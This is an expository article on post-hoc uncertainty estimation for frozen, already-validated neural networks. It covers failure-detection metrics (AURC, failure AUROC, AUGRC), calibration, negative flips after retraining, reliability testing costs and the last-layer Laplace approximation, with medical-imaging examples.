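# Post-hoc uncertainty estimation for frozen and already-validated neural networks

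## Silent failures, confidence scores and how failure detection is measured

Post-hoc uncertainty estimation adds a component to a trained neural network that scores how likely each output is to be wrong, without changing the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It matters most where the network has already been tested and approved, as in medical imaging, because new weights could require new tests. The component may be a probability distribution over the network's last layer, a measure of how far an input lies from the training data, a set of repeated runs on altered inputs, or a second model that learns to predict the first one's mistakes. Some researchers consider these additions unnecessary because the scores a network already outputs are enough, while others think reliable warnings require a network trained anew with uncertainty built in.

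Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on photographs of hives, shingles and cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection) from two Korean emergency departments. They then fixed the weights and tested the network on 100 photographs, each of a different patient, from a hospital that had played no part in its development. The network classified 96 of them correctly. Its recorded probabilities for the four wrong labels were 0.69, 0.73, 0.97 and 1.00. A rule that sends every image below 0.80 to a clinician catches the first two errors and misses the other two, and it also flags four correctly labelled images. No threshold on the recorded probabilities can catch the error at 1.00 without flagging all 100 photographs, because 84 images, 83 of them correctly labelled,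 share that maximum value.

The last two errors are silent failures, which are wrong outputs that nothing in the system flags. In a later phase of the same study, nine clinicians classified the photographs with the network's label shown beside each one but no probability, so all four errors were silent for them.

The network was frozen, meaning that its weights no longer changed, and the researchers had tested those weights on outside data. This was only modest validation, because all 100 photographs were known in advance to show one of the three diseases. A post-hoc estimator would leave all 100 labels unchanged and add a score from another source, such as the distance between a new photograph and the training photographs in the network's internal representation. That distance could have flagged the image that scored 1.00 if the image was unlike anything in the training set, but it would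 not have helped if the image looked like a textbook case of the wrong disease. Lee and colleagues thresholded only the network's own probability, and four errors would in any case be too few to choose between estimators.

### From features to probabilities

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that the layer before the last computes are the features, written *h* here. The last layer combines them linearly into one raw score per class, the logit: for class *k*, the logit is $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are that layer's weights. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

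$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 for hives, shingles and cellulitis into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The network outputs the most probable class as its label, and that class's probability, here 0.94, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The MSP is the usual baseline for a confidence score, a number for each output that should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) lists several other scores that need only the logits, such as the largest logit or the gap between the two largest. No score could beat the MSP at separating right labels from wrong ones if the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, but training doesn't guarantee that they are.

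Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. The probabilities also sum to one over the network's classes, whatever the input. The skin-lesion network would therefore classify a photograph of eczema as hives, shingles or cellulitis, possibly with a probability of 0.99.

### Held-out data, distribution shift and two kinds of uncertainty

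Many estimators have settings that must be tuned on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the network never saw in training. Cattelan and Silva, for instance, split the 50,000 labelled photographs in ImageNet's validation set into 5,000 for tuning their scores and 45,000 for evaluating them. Without such a split, the results would unfairly favor the estimators with the most settings.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a network meets in use and its training data. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) divide shifts by whether the right answer is still among the network's classes. Under a covariate shift, the right answer is still available, but the image may be blurred, come from another hospital's scanner, or show a breed of animal missing from the training set. Under a new-class shift, every label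 the network can give is wrong. The outside hospital in the skin-lesion study brought at most a covariate shift, while the eczema photograph would be a new class. Networks also make mistakes on inputs just like the training data.

In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a photograph too blurred to tell shingles from cellulitis, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and more training data could reduce it. An example is a rash on a part of the body that hardly any training photograph showed. Gillis and Trappenberg call this division a modelling convention, not a property of the data, because the same variability may count as either kind depending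 on the type of model and its inputs. For example, if the skin-lesion network also received the patient's temperature, some of the ambiguity in the blurred photograph might go away.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to tell apart in measurements. Jaeger and colleagues compared two scores that supposedly track them. The aleatoric score did better on ordinary test images, as theory predicts, but the epistemic score showed no matching advantage under shift. So the phrase "capturing epistemic uncertainty" describes how an estimator is constructed and doesn't establish that it finds more errors.

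### Accepting, flagging and counting the errors that get through

Every method in this field ends in the same decision rule. For an input *x* with confidence score *g(x)* and a threshold τ, the system accepts the network's output if *g(x)* ≥ τ and otherwise flags it, for a human, an older system or some safe fallback to handle. Raising the threshold flags more. Two quantities describe the outcome on *N* test inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs whose output the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted outputs:

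$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau] \qquad\qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the network's output on input *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the skin-lesion study, a threshold of 0.80 gives a coverage of 94% and a selective risk of 2 in 94, about 2.1%, compared with 4% when the system accepts everything.

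The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. With a good score, risk falls steadily as coverage shrinks. But Cattelan and Silva show that for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate ImageNet classifier, risk under the MSP never drops below 5% and even rises at low coverage, because some of the model's most confident predictions are wrong.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, condenses the curve into one number. Sort the predictions from highest score to lowest, let $e_k$ be the number of wrong ones among the top *k*, and average the selective risk over all the cut-off points:

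$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k}{k}$$

A lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) expresses the population AURC as the expected selective risk when the threshold is the score of a randomly drawn input. A score that orders predictions at random has, on average, an AURC equal to the network's overall error rate. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) also uses this reference point for networks that outline organs and tumours, whose outputs can be partly wrong.

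Failure AUROC measures ordering alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_r$ right and $n_w$ wrong outputs,

$$\text{failure AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_r\,n_w}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) > g(x_j)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = g(x_j)]\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that every correct output outscores every wrong one, and 0.5 is what chance gives.

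### Ten predictions under two scores

Suppose a frozen network labels ten images and gets two wrong. Two estimators, A and B, score the same ten labels. The table ranks the labels separately by each estimator's score, so a row may show a different image for A than for B. The selective risk is the error rate if the system accepts the labels in that row and all the rows above it.

| Accepted | Score A | Label | Selective risk (A) | Score B | Label | Selective risk (B) |
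|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0.85 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0.84 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0.83 | wrong | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.96 | right | 0 | 0.82 | right | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.95 | right | 0 | 0.81 | right | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.94 | right | 0 | 0.79 | right | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.93 | right | 0 | 0.78 | right | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.92 | wrong | 0.125 | 0.77 | right | 0.125 |
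| 9 | 0.91 | right | 0.111 | 0.76 | wrong | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.90 | wrong | 0.200 | 0.75 | right | 0.200 |

The selective risks under A add up to 0.436, for an AURC of 0.044. Under B they add up to 1.640, for an AURC of 0.164. Failure AUROC is the fraction of the 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of one right and one wrong label in which the right label has the higher score. Under A this happens in 15 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.94. Under B it happens in 9, for an AUROC of 0.56, which is barely better than chance.

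An AURC of 0.044 means little without knowing what was achievable. Even a perfect score, with both errors at the bottom, cannot reach zero here, because accepting nine or ten outputs lets an error in; its AURC is 0.031. A random score averages 0.2. Cattelan and Silva define normalised AURC as the position between these two marks, with R the network's overall error rate:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{R - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

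It is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. Score A comes to 0.07 and score B to 0.79.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

A is much better than B at catching errors, but its scores are much worse as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the labels are right. The five labels with the lowest A scores have an average stated probability of 0.92, yet only three of them are right. B averages 0.77 for its lower five labels and 0.83 for its upper five, and four of the five are right in each group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed accuracy over such groups, weighted by group size. It is 0.175 for A and 0.03 for B.

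Scores can rank failures well and still be poorly calibrated, because AURC and failure AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every A score changes neither measure but makes calibration far worse. An operator who only needs a cut-off can therefore do without calibrated scores. A threshold of 0.93 for A accepts seven outputs, all correct, even if 0.93 is not the true probability of being correct. The cut-off usually comes from held-out data, and its guarantee holds only while new data resemble it. Jaeger and colleagues set a threshold on held-out images to keep the error rate below 15%. The limit held on fresh images of the same kind, but the error rate began to exceed it once they corrupted the images.

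A low ECE does not rule out silent failures. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI scans. On 450 test patients it was 96% accurate with an ECE of 0.0165, but ECE is an average and does not show how confident the network was in its wrong labels. If a network labels 400 scans at 96% confidence and 16 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on those scans, and no threshold below 0.96 catches any of the 16. The skin-lesion network had an ECE of only 0.02, but it assigned probabilities of 0.97 and 1.00 to two of its four wrong labels.

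The bone-lesion classifier in *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* made none of its examined errors with confidence above 0.78, so a cut-off at 0.80 would have sent every observed missed malignancy to a human. The errors came from the best-performing fold of each training run, so this result probably overstates performance. The errors' maximum confidence also doesn't show how many correct outputs the cut-off would flag.

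### Comparing methods that change the classifier

Failure AUROC is a fair comparison of A and B because both score the same ten labels with the same two errors. Suppose the network is then retrained to produce better uncertainty estimates, and the new version gets four of the ten images wrong but gives those four the lowest scores. Its failure AUROC is 1, but its AURC is 0.113, more than twice that of the original network with score A. At 70% coverage, one of its seven accepted labels is wrong, while the original has no errors among its accepted labels. The retrained network does better on failure AUROC because the errors it added are easy to detect.

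Jaeger and colleagues' main objection to failure AUROC is that each classifier makes its own errors, so the methods being compared may be scored on different sets of errors. They found this problem in a published comparison on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, a second network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class, had beaten Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs with random units switched off, on failure AUROC for both. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result, but dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on both benchmarks (0.0052 against 0.0053, and 0.067 against 0.073; lower is better), though the gap on CIFAR-10 is tiny. Averaging over runs can also change a predicted label without changing the weights, so even some methods for frozen networks alter the set of errors.

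AURC avoids the trap because it penalises every accepted error, including errors that a better classifier would not have made. Normalised AURC does not avoid it. The retrained network above has a normalised AURC of 0 because its errors all have the lowest confidence scores. Normalised AURC is the right measure of how much of the achievable gain an estimator extracts from a given network, and it stays comparable when networks differ in accuracy. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) presents an older correction, excess AURC, as comparable across models. Excess AURC subtracts the perfect score's AURC without dividing, and it is only roughly comparable. A random score is equally useless on both networks, but its excess AURC is 0.17 on the one with two errors and 0.29 on the one with four.

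AURC has a fault of its own. An error at the very top of the ranking enters the selective risk at every cut-off, and at the first few cut-offs it dominates. With ten predictions an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error in last place 0.01, a ratio of 29 to 1. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a real comparison on CIFAR-10 in which the method with the better accuracy and the better ordering had the worse AURC, because of a handful of confident errors out of 446. The images behind them were ambiguous or carried a wrong reference label. Traub and colleagues propose to divide the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. The resulting area, AUGRC, has a closed form in terms of accuracy, written *a*:

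$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{failure AUROC})\cdot a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or ordering improves and the other stays the same. It is 0.03 for the original network with score A, 0.08 for the retrained network and 0.09 for the original network with score B, and AURC ranks the three in the same order. The two measures disagree more on real benchmarks. When Traub and colleagues switched from AURC to AUGRC, the best three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six datasets. Most published comparisons still report AURC. A large difference in AURC is probably reliable, but a small one may come from a few mislabelled images.

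Ties and rounding also distort these measures. Jaeger and colleagues point out that some older AURC code ordered tied predictions arbitrarily, which adds noise when many scores equal exactly 1. Such ties are common. On one of their networks, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounded so many softmax outputs to 1 that failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.86. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 0.95 with the same weights and labels.

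### Unusual inputs are not the same as errors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to tell inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, whether or not the network is wrong on them. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate how this differs from failure detection with an imaginary classifier that separates apes from bears. The classifier correctly labels a picture of an ape from a breed missing from the training set. A test of OOD detection rewards a low confidence score on this picture, but a test of failure detection counts it as a false alarm, because rejecting the picture reduces coverage without preventing an error. Conversely, if the network labels an ordinary bear "ape", OOD detection rewards a high score on a wrong answer.

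In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures, 10 show unfamiliar breeds. The network misclassifies 1 of those 10 and 5 of the 90 familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 10 unfamiliar pictures, but rejecting them lowers selective risk only from 6% to 5 in 90, or 5.6%.

Detecting outliers and detecting failures are the same task when the input belongs to a new class. A meerkat given to the ape-and-bear classifier is both out of distribution and certain to be mislabeled. Jaeger and colleagues found that scores from the OOD literature did best mainly on images from unrelated datasets. In their new-class tests, they count every new-class input as a failure and remove ordinary misclassifications from the test set, so that an estimator built to detect new classes is not penalized for missing those errors. For covariate shifts, they test estimators against the network's actual errors, because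 whether a dim photograph of a familiar animal is an outlier is a matter of judgment, while the network's label for it is either right or wrong.

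## The case for leaving a validated network unchanged

What engineers learn by testing a network, including which inputs it gets wrong, applies only to the weights they tested. A validated network in a safety-critical product may come with four kinds of evidence. Test results give its error rate on labelled cases. A formal proof establishes that its output meets some requirement for every input in a defined region, for example that no small change in brightness alters the label. A hazard analysis lists the errors that could hurt someone and the safeguard against each, and a field record counts the failures in use. Retraining changes the weights, and engineers have none of this evidence for the new ones. This is the main argument for freezing the network and adding an external error signal.

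*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that inferring software reliability from past operation requires the probability of failure to stay the same in future use. Assessors therefore assume that any change to the system, or to the conditions of its use, invalidates the earlier evidence, which would mean repeating the tests from scratch for every new version. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after an update to a vehicle's software or decision model, earlier real or simulated miles may no longer indicate safety.

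Proofs carry over to an updated network only a little better. One way to prove a property of a network is to split the problem repeatedly into cases until each is simple enough to settle. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the tree of cases from the old network's proof to speed up the proof for an updated one. The verifier still has to settle every case with the new weights, and the property may turn out to be false. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes how to avoid a new proof by proving the property for a whole interval of weight values at once, which covers any update that stays inside the interval. Wider intervals cover larger updates, but they loosen the computed range of outputs until the proof no longer goes through. A slight adjustment to a network could fit inside such intervals, but a network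 retrained from random starting weights probably would not.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

The argument for freezing would be weak if retraining reliably produced a near-copy. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, tested this on image classifiers. They call an input a negative flip if the old network labels it correctly and the new one labels it wrongly. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of such inputs among all *N* test inputs:

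$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{old label}_i \text{ is right and new label}_i \text{ is wrong}]$$

Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet. The two networks had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, but the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of images that the first network classified correctly and the second got wrong, was 6.44%, or about 3,200 of the 50,000 validation images. Replacing the ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate to 25.85%. That update corrected the predictions for about 9% of the images, but the NFR was still 4.89%. They also found negative flips when the new network started from the old one's weights.

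A real update usually changes the training data too. For *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) redrew the training set of each of nine chemistry benchmarks ten times with replacement and trained a small network on every draw. Between two such networks, accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while the predicted class differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. This share, called churn, includes changes for the better, so it overstates the harm. On BACE, a two-class benchmark, churn was 16.1%, and about half of that, or 8% of the molecules, must be negative flips. Two redrawn training sets also share only about 40% of their examples, so an update that adds a few new cases would probably change fewer predictions.

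Language models regress in the same way. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives examples of regressions in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code generation, and notes that negative flips can occur even when an update clearly improves overall performance.

For a hazard analysis, which errors a network makes matters more than how many. Take two versions of a network that each make 100 errors in 10,000 cases and share 60 of them. Both have an error rate of 1%, so they would look equivalent in a report that gave only accuracy. But the new version makes 40 errors that the old one did not, an NFR of 0.4%. The engineers may have found that most of the old errors happened at night and added a second sensor for night-time use. They have no reason to think that the sensor covers the 40 new errors. An overlap of 60% is low but realistic.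 The two ResNet-18s shared about 79% of their errors, and two BACE networks shared about 64%.

Training methods can reduce negative flips but have not eliminated them. Yan and colleagues penalised differences between the new network's logits and the old one's, with extra weight on training examples that the old network got right. This cut the negative flip rate (NFR) from 6.44% to 2.35% but raised the new network's error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Using an average of 16 networks for both the old and new versions brought the NFR down to 1.70%, but each version then needed 16 times as much computation to run. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) concludes that eliminating negative flips completely is infeasible even between successive passes over the data in a single training run. Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old network gives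 an NFR of zero but no improvement.

### Equal on the test set, different under shift

Some differences between retrained networks do not appear on the test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted which copies would do better on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure could return any of many networks that do equally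 well on the test set.

Pairs of copies also gave different labels for 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. The copies were only 26% accurate on ObjectNet, so in many of these cases both labels were probably wrong. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network 30 times from the same pretrained weights, and these copies differed less. Pairs gave different labels for 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images, but the copies' accuracy on images with altered contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

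The same paper also compares ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and differ only in their random initialisation before fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types in the training data but differed considerably in calibration on the fifth. A confidence threshold that works for one of these two could therefore fail for the other, so retraining may invalidate the error signal as well as the classifier.

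Underspecification also applies to the validated network, which is one arbitrary result of its training procedure. Until someone tests it with the new camera, its behaviour with that camera is as uncertain as that of any retrained copy. Freezing the network does not improve that behaviour, but it means the test result stays valid.

### The cost of repeating the tests

Small error rates are expensive to demonstrate. Consider a requirement that the error rate be below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A network with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gets through *n* independent tests without an error with probability $(1-0.0001)^n$. The engineers need enough tests to make that piece of luck no more than 5% likely:

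$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a network's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent labelled cases with no errors, or about 47,400 with one error. A retrained network has to be tested again, and it may fail even if it meets the required error rate. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without an error. The developers also need fresh cases if they used the old ones to retrain the network or to choose among several candidates, because the old cases are then no longer independent of the network.

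Independence is a strong assumption even for fresh data. Thirty thousand consecutive video frames from a few drives contain far less evidence than 30,000 separate situations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds without assuming independence. Showing that road deaths are rare enough takes much more data. According to *Certified Control* (2021), autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below the human rate of one per 100 million miles. If every update restarted the count, a fleet that received new weights every few months might never reach that total.

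One could reply that the old record should count for something, since the retrained network is probably better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much. Let $p_A$ be the old system's known probability of failure and *c* the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the worst value that its expected probability of failure, $E[p_B]$, could have is

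$$E[p_B] \le 1 - (1 - p_A)\,c$$

For $p_A = 0.0001$ and *c* = 0.99, the bound is 0.0101, about a hundred times the old rate. It is this high because, in the worst case, the remaining 1% of doubt stands for a system that always fails. A few tests would rule out such a system, but not one that fails rarely.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that assessors who use the old system's reliability as the starting estimate for the new one end up too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly better. Suppose the old system's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, and the improvement reduces the 0.01 to 0.001. A thousand tests of the new system without a failure would practically rule out 0.01 but leave a 29% chance of 0.001, because a rarer failure is more likely to go undetected. The new system's expected failure probability is then about 0.00036, while an assessor who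 started from the old odds would estimate about 0.0001.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider adding an independent safety monitor that can trigger a safety action. If the monitor does no harm, the combined system fails only in situations where the old system also failed, so its failure probability cannot be higher, whatever the old value was. In their analysis, as the old system's failure-free record grows, the assessor's confidence that the combined system meets its target approaches their confidence that the monitor does no harm. With a long enough record, an assessor who is 99% sure the monitor does no harm could be close to 99% sure of the target before the combined system has run at all. This argument does not apply to a retrained network, which can fail in situations the old one handled correctly.

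The subset argument depends on a safe fallback. A false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a motorway, or sends an urgent scan to the back of a queue, creates a failure that the old system did not have.

### Degrees of intrusion

Even if the weights stay fixed, an added component can change the output or the software around the network, so some of the earlier validation evidence may no longer apply. The table orders additions by how far they reach into the network, and each row's requirements include those of the rows above it. The table does not cover what a regulator would count as a change.

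| Degree of intrusion | What the addition does | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outputs only | Computes a score from the logits or probabilities | The score, its threshold and the fallback |
| Reads internal activations | Computes a score from features or other values inside the network | The software that extracts these values |
| Runs the network several times | Compares runs on altered inputs, or with randomly altered units or weights, but keeps the original label | Running time and computing load |
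| Replaces the reported output | Reports an averaged prediction or withholds the answer | Accuracy and hazard analysis of the new outputs |
| Alters some layers | Changes weights, for example by retraining the last layer, so that the network is no longer frozen | Everything |

The same method can change a validated system to different degrees, depending on how the system uses its result. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) classifies Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation, which fits a probability distribution around the trained weights, as methods that do not preserve a network's predictions. Both can still estimate uncertainty with a lower degree of change if the system reports the label from the original run and uses the other results only as a score.

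The reported label should come from the validated network alone, because the extra runs used to estimate uncertainty may use weights that nobody has validated. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) drew weights from a Laplace approximation for a network that classifies faults in electrical supply. Three of the resulting versions labelled the same signal correctly but relied on different parts of it.

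Bergna and colleagues' method leaves the network's weights and predictions unchanged, so it belongs with the methods that read internal activations. It runs the training inputs through the network once and stores the raw inputs to each unit in chosen layers. In those layers, it then replaces the activation function, the fixed function that turns a unit's raw input into its output, with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The mean of this process is the original activation function. The stored points lie exactly on that mean, so fitting the process to them changes only the variance, which is small near the stored points and grows with distance from them. The method passes this variance through the remaining layers to the output. However, it puts new software in the middle of the network, so an engineer would want to run both versions on the original test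 set and confirm that the labels match.

Abstaining also replaces the network's output, even though the network stays the same. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds an abstention option to a single fixed model and counts every correct answer lost to an abstention as a negative flip. The method tunes the abstention threshold on held-out images to limit these losses.

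### Known errors in a frozen network

Freezing a network preserves its known errors along with the evidence about it. *Certified Control* mentions Tesla owners who showed on social media that their own cars repeated mistakes that had led to fatal accidents. A frozen network repeats its mistakes in every product that contains it. An uncertainty estimator helps only if it flags the inputs that cause these errors and a safe fallback can take over in time.

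The validation evidence is also less useful once the network's use has changed. A hospital that replaces its scanner can no longer rely on the old test results, so it needs new tests whether or not it retrains. If the network has no class for an image, as with the eczema photograph given to the skin-lesion classifier, an estimator can at best flag the image, and only a new or extended network can label it correctly. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) states that negative flips are most likely when an update adds classes. Yan and colleagues measured a negative flip rate of 8.05% on the original 500 classes when they went from 500 to 1,000.

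When the use has not changed, the amount of testing a replacement needs depends largely on the old network's error rate. If the old network makes 5 errors in 10,000 cases, a retrained version must get through about 6,000 test cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that it does better. If the old network makes 1 error in 10,000, the retrained version needs about 30,000. Keeping the weights therefore preserves the most evidence when the network is accurate and has a long record. It would preserve little for the skin-lesion classifier, which had only a small outside test.

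Error rates also don't measure severity. A single known error that can kill, and that no monitor catches in time, is reason enough to retrain, even if the new version makes more harmless mistakes.

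## Fitting a probability distribution over the last layer's weights

The Laplace approximation estimates how far a network's weights can move before the network fits its training data noticeably worse. If weights within that range give very different outputs for the same input, the network's output for that input is uncertain. The calculation needs the frozen network and its training data but no further training. David MacKay applied Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century mathematics to neural networks in the early 1990s. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) surveys modern variants, introduces a software library for them and compares them on image benchmarks.

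### Trained weights as the peak of a distribution

Training looks for the weights θ with the lowest loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the *N* training examples and is large when the network gives the right labels low probabilities. The last term, weight decay, penalises large weights. Minimising this loss is the same as finding the most probable weights in a Bayesian calculation. The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes the weights before any data. Here it is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight, and λ is the prior precision. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the training data *D*:

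$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{e^{-L(\theta)}}{Z}$$

*Z* is the constant that makes the total probability one. The weights with the lowest loss, $\hat\theta$, therefore have the highest posterior probability. Training code usually averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it. When it does, λ is *N* times the weight-decay setting. With 50,000 examples and a setting of 0.0005, λ is 25.

Nobody can compute the posterior of a real network exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces the loss near $\hat\theta$ with a second-order expansion:

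$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat\theta$, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. Putting the expansion into the posterior gives *e* to the power of a negative quadratic, which is a Gaussian:

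$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\, S), \qquad S = H^{-1}$$

The Gaussian is centred on the frozen weights, and its covariance *S* is the inverse of the curvature. The curvature is high, and the variance therefore small, where a small change in the weights would make the fit much worse. The variance is large where the training data hardly constrain the weights, up to the prior variance of 1/λ.

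### The variance of a logit

In the last-layer version, the Gaussian covers only the last layer's weights, and every earlier weight stays at its trained value. The features *h* of an input are then fixed numbers. For a classifier with two classes, one logit $z = w \cdot h$ is enough, with a bias included by adding a constant 1 to the features. The probability of the positive class is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Hessian is

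$$H = \sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n)\,h_n h_n^{\top} + \lambda I$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the network gives the positive class on training example *n*. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the logit has mean $\hat w \cdot h$, its original value, and variance

$$v = h^{\top} S\, h$$

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses this variance to correct the classifier's probabilities.

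Suppose a last layer has two features and no bias, and the second feature was zero on every training image. The training images don't constrain the second weight, so weight decay has pulled it to zero. Let the first weight be 1, the training data's curvature along it 99.2, and λ 0.8. The variance of the first weight is then 1/(99.2 + 0.8) = 0.01, and that of the second is 1/0.8 = 1.25. A familiar image with features (4, 0) and an unfamiliar image with features (4, 4) both have a logit of 4, because the second weight is zero, so the frozen network gives both a probability of 0.98. The variance of the logit is 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 for the familiar image and 0.16 + 16 × 1.25, or about 20, for the unfamiliar one.

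### From variance to probability

To turn the variance into a confidence score, average $\sigma(z)$ over the Gaussian. This integral has no closed form, but the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, Φ, has nearly the same S-shape as σ. Stretching Φ to match the slope of σ at zero gives $\sigma(z) \approx \Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,z)$, and the average of Φ over a Gaussian does have a closed form. Converting back from Φ to σ gives the probit formula:

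$$p(\text{positive}) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat w \cdot h}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

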